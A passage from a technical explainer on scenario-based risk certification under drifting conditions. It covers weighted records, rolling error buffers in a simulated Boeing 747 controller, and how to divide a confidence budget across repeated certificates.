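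For a changing distribution, they offer only a simulation of a path-planning problem in which obstacles moved back and forth. Each record's weight was proportional to its step number, so recent records counted more. Over 100 steps, the risk stayed below the limit of 0.10 at least 90% of the time, as intended. But this weighting adapts more slowly the longer it runs, because half the weight always lies in the most recent 29% of steps, which is 29 steps at step 100 and about 290 at step 1,000.

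The weighting affects only the estimate of θ. The method still draws new scenarios from the current distribution at every step, so it doesn't solve the problem of outdated data. It also has to measure the risk of every design. In two of the paper's experiments this took 10,000 samples per design, the equivalent of 100 days of operation in the running example. The method therefore suits an engineer with a fast simulator that follows the drift.

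A rolling buffer replaces old data automatically. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* describes a controller that stores the difference between each predicted and measured output. At every step it draws its scenarios from these stored errors, and new errors replace the oldest. In a simulation of a Boeing 747 with a buffer of 50 errors, the sensor noise fell and rose again before a steady wind began. The adaptive controller violated its constraints 11 times, compared with 97 for a standard controller that made no allowance for prediction errors. When the noise increased, violations became more frequent until the buffer reflected the new noise level.

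The theorem requires stationary errors, so it doesn't cover the adaptive version. Even with stationary errors, it bounds the violation probability only for errors drawn from the buffer, and a buffer of 50 errors has a 61% chance of containing no example of an error that occurs 1% of the time. The theorem would also require 19,497 scenarios for the aircraft at a risk of 0.10, whereas the adaptive simulation used 25. The results are evidence that the method reacts usefully to changing noise, but they don't certify it under drift.

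In the running example, a rolling buffer of 953 runs would also take 9.5 days to fill with only new data. Without a detector, the operator would not know that the design still relied partly on old conditions.

### The confidence that each certificate uses

Every new certificate brings another chance of error. If an operator issues ten certificates with 99% confidence each, the probability that at least one is false can be as high as 10%. Restarting a failed test from the beginning adds to this probability in the same way. Continuing a betting test after a violation does not, because it is still the same test.

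To keep the total at 1% over any number of certificates, the operator can again use shares that shrink in proportion to 1/r². The first test then needs 100 clean runs instead of 90, and the fifth needs 163. For full redesigns with a total β of one in a million, the fifth needs about 1,100 scenarios instead of 953. The budget must also include certificates that the operator later replaces, because each was in force for a time and could have been false.
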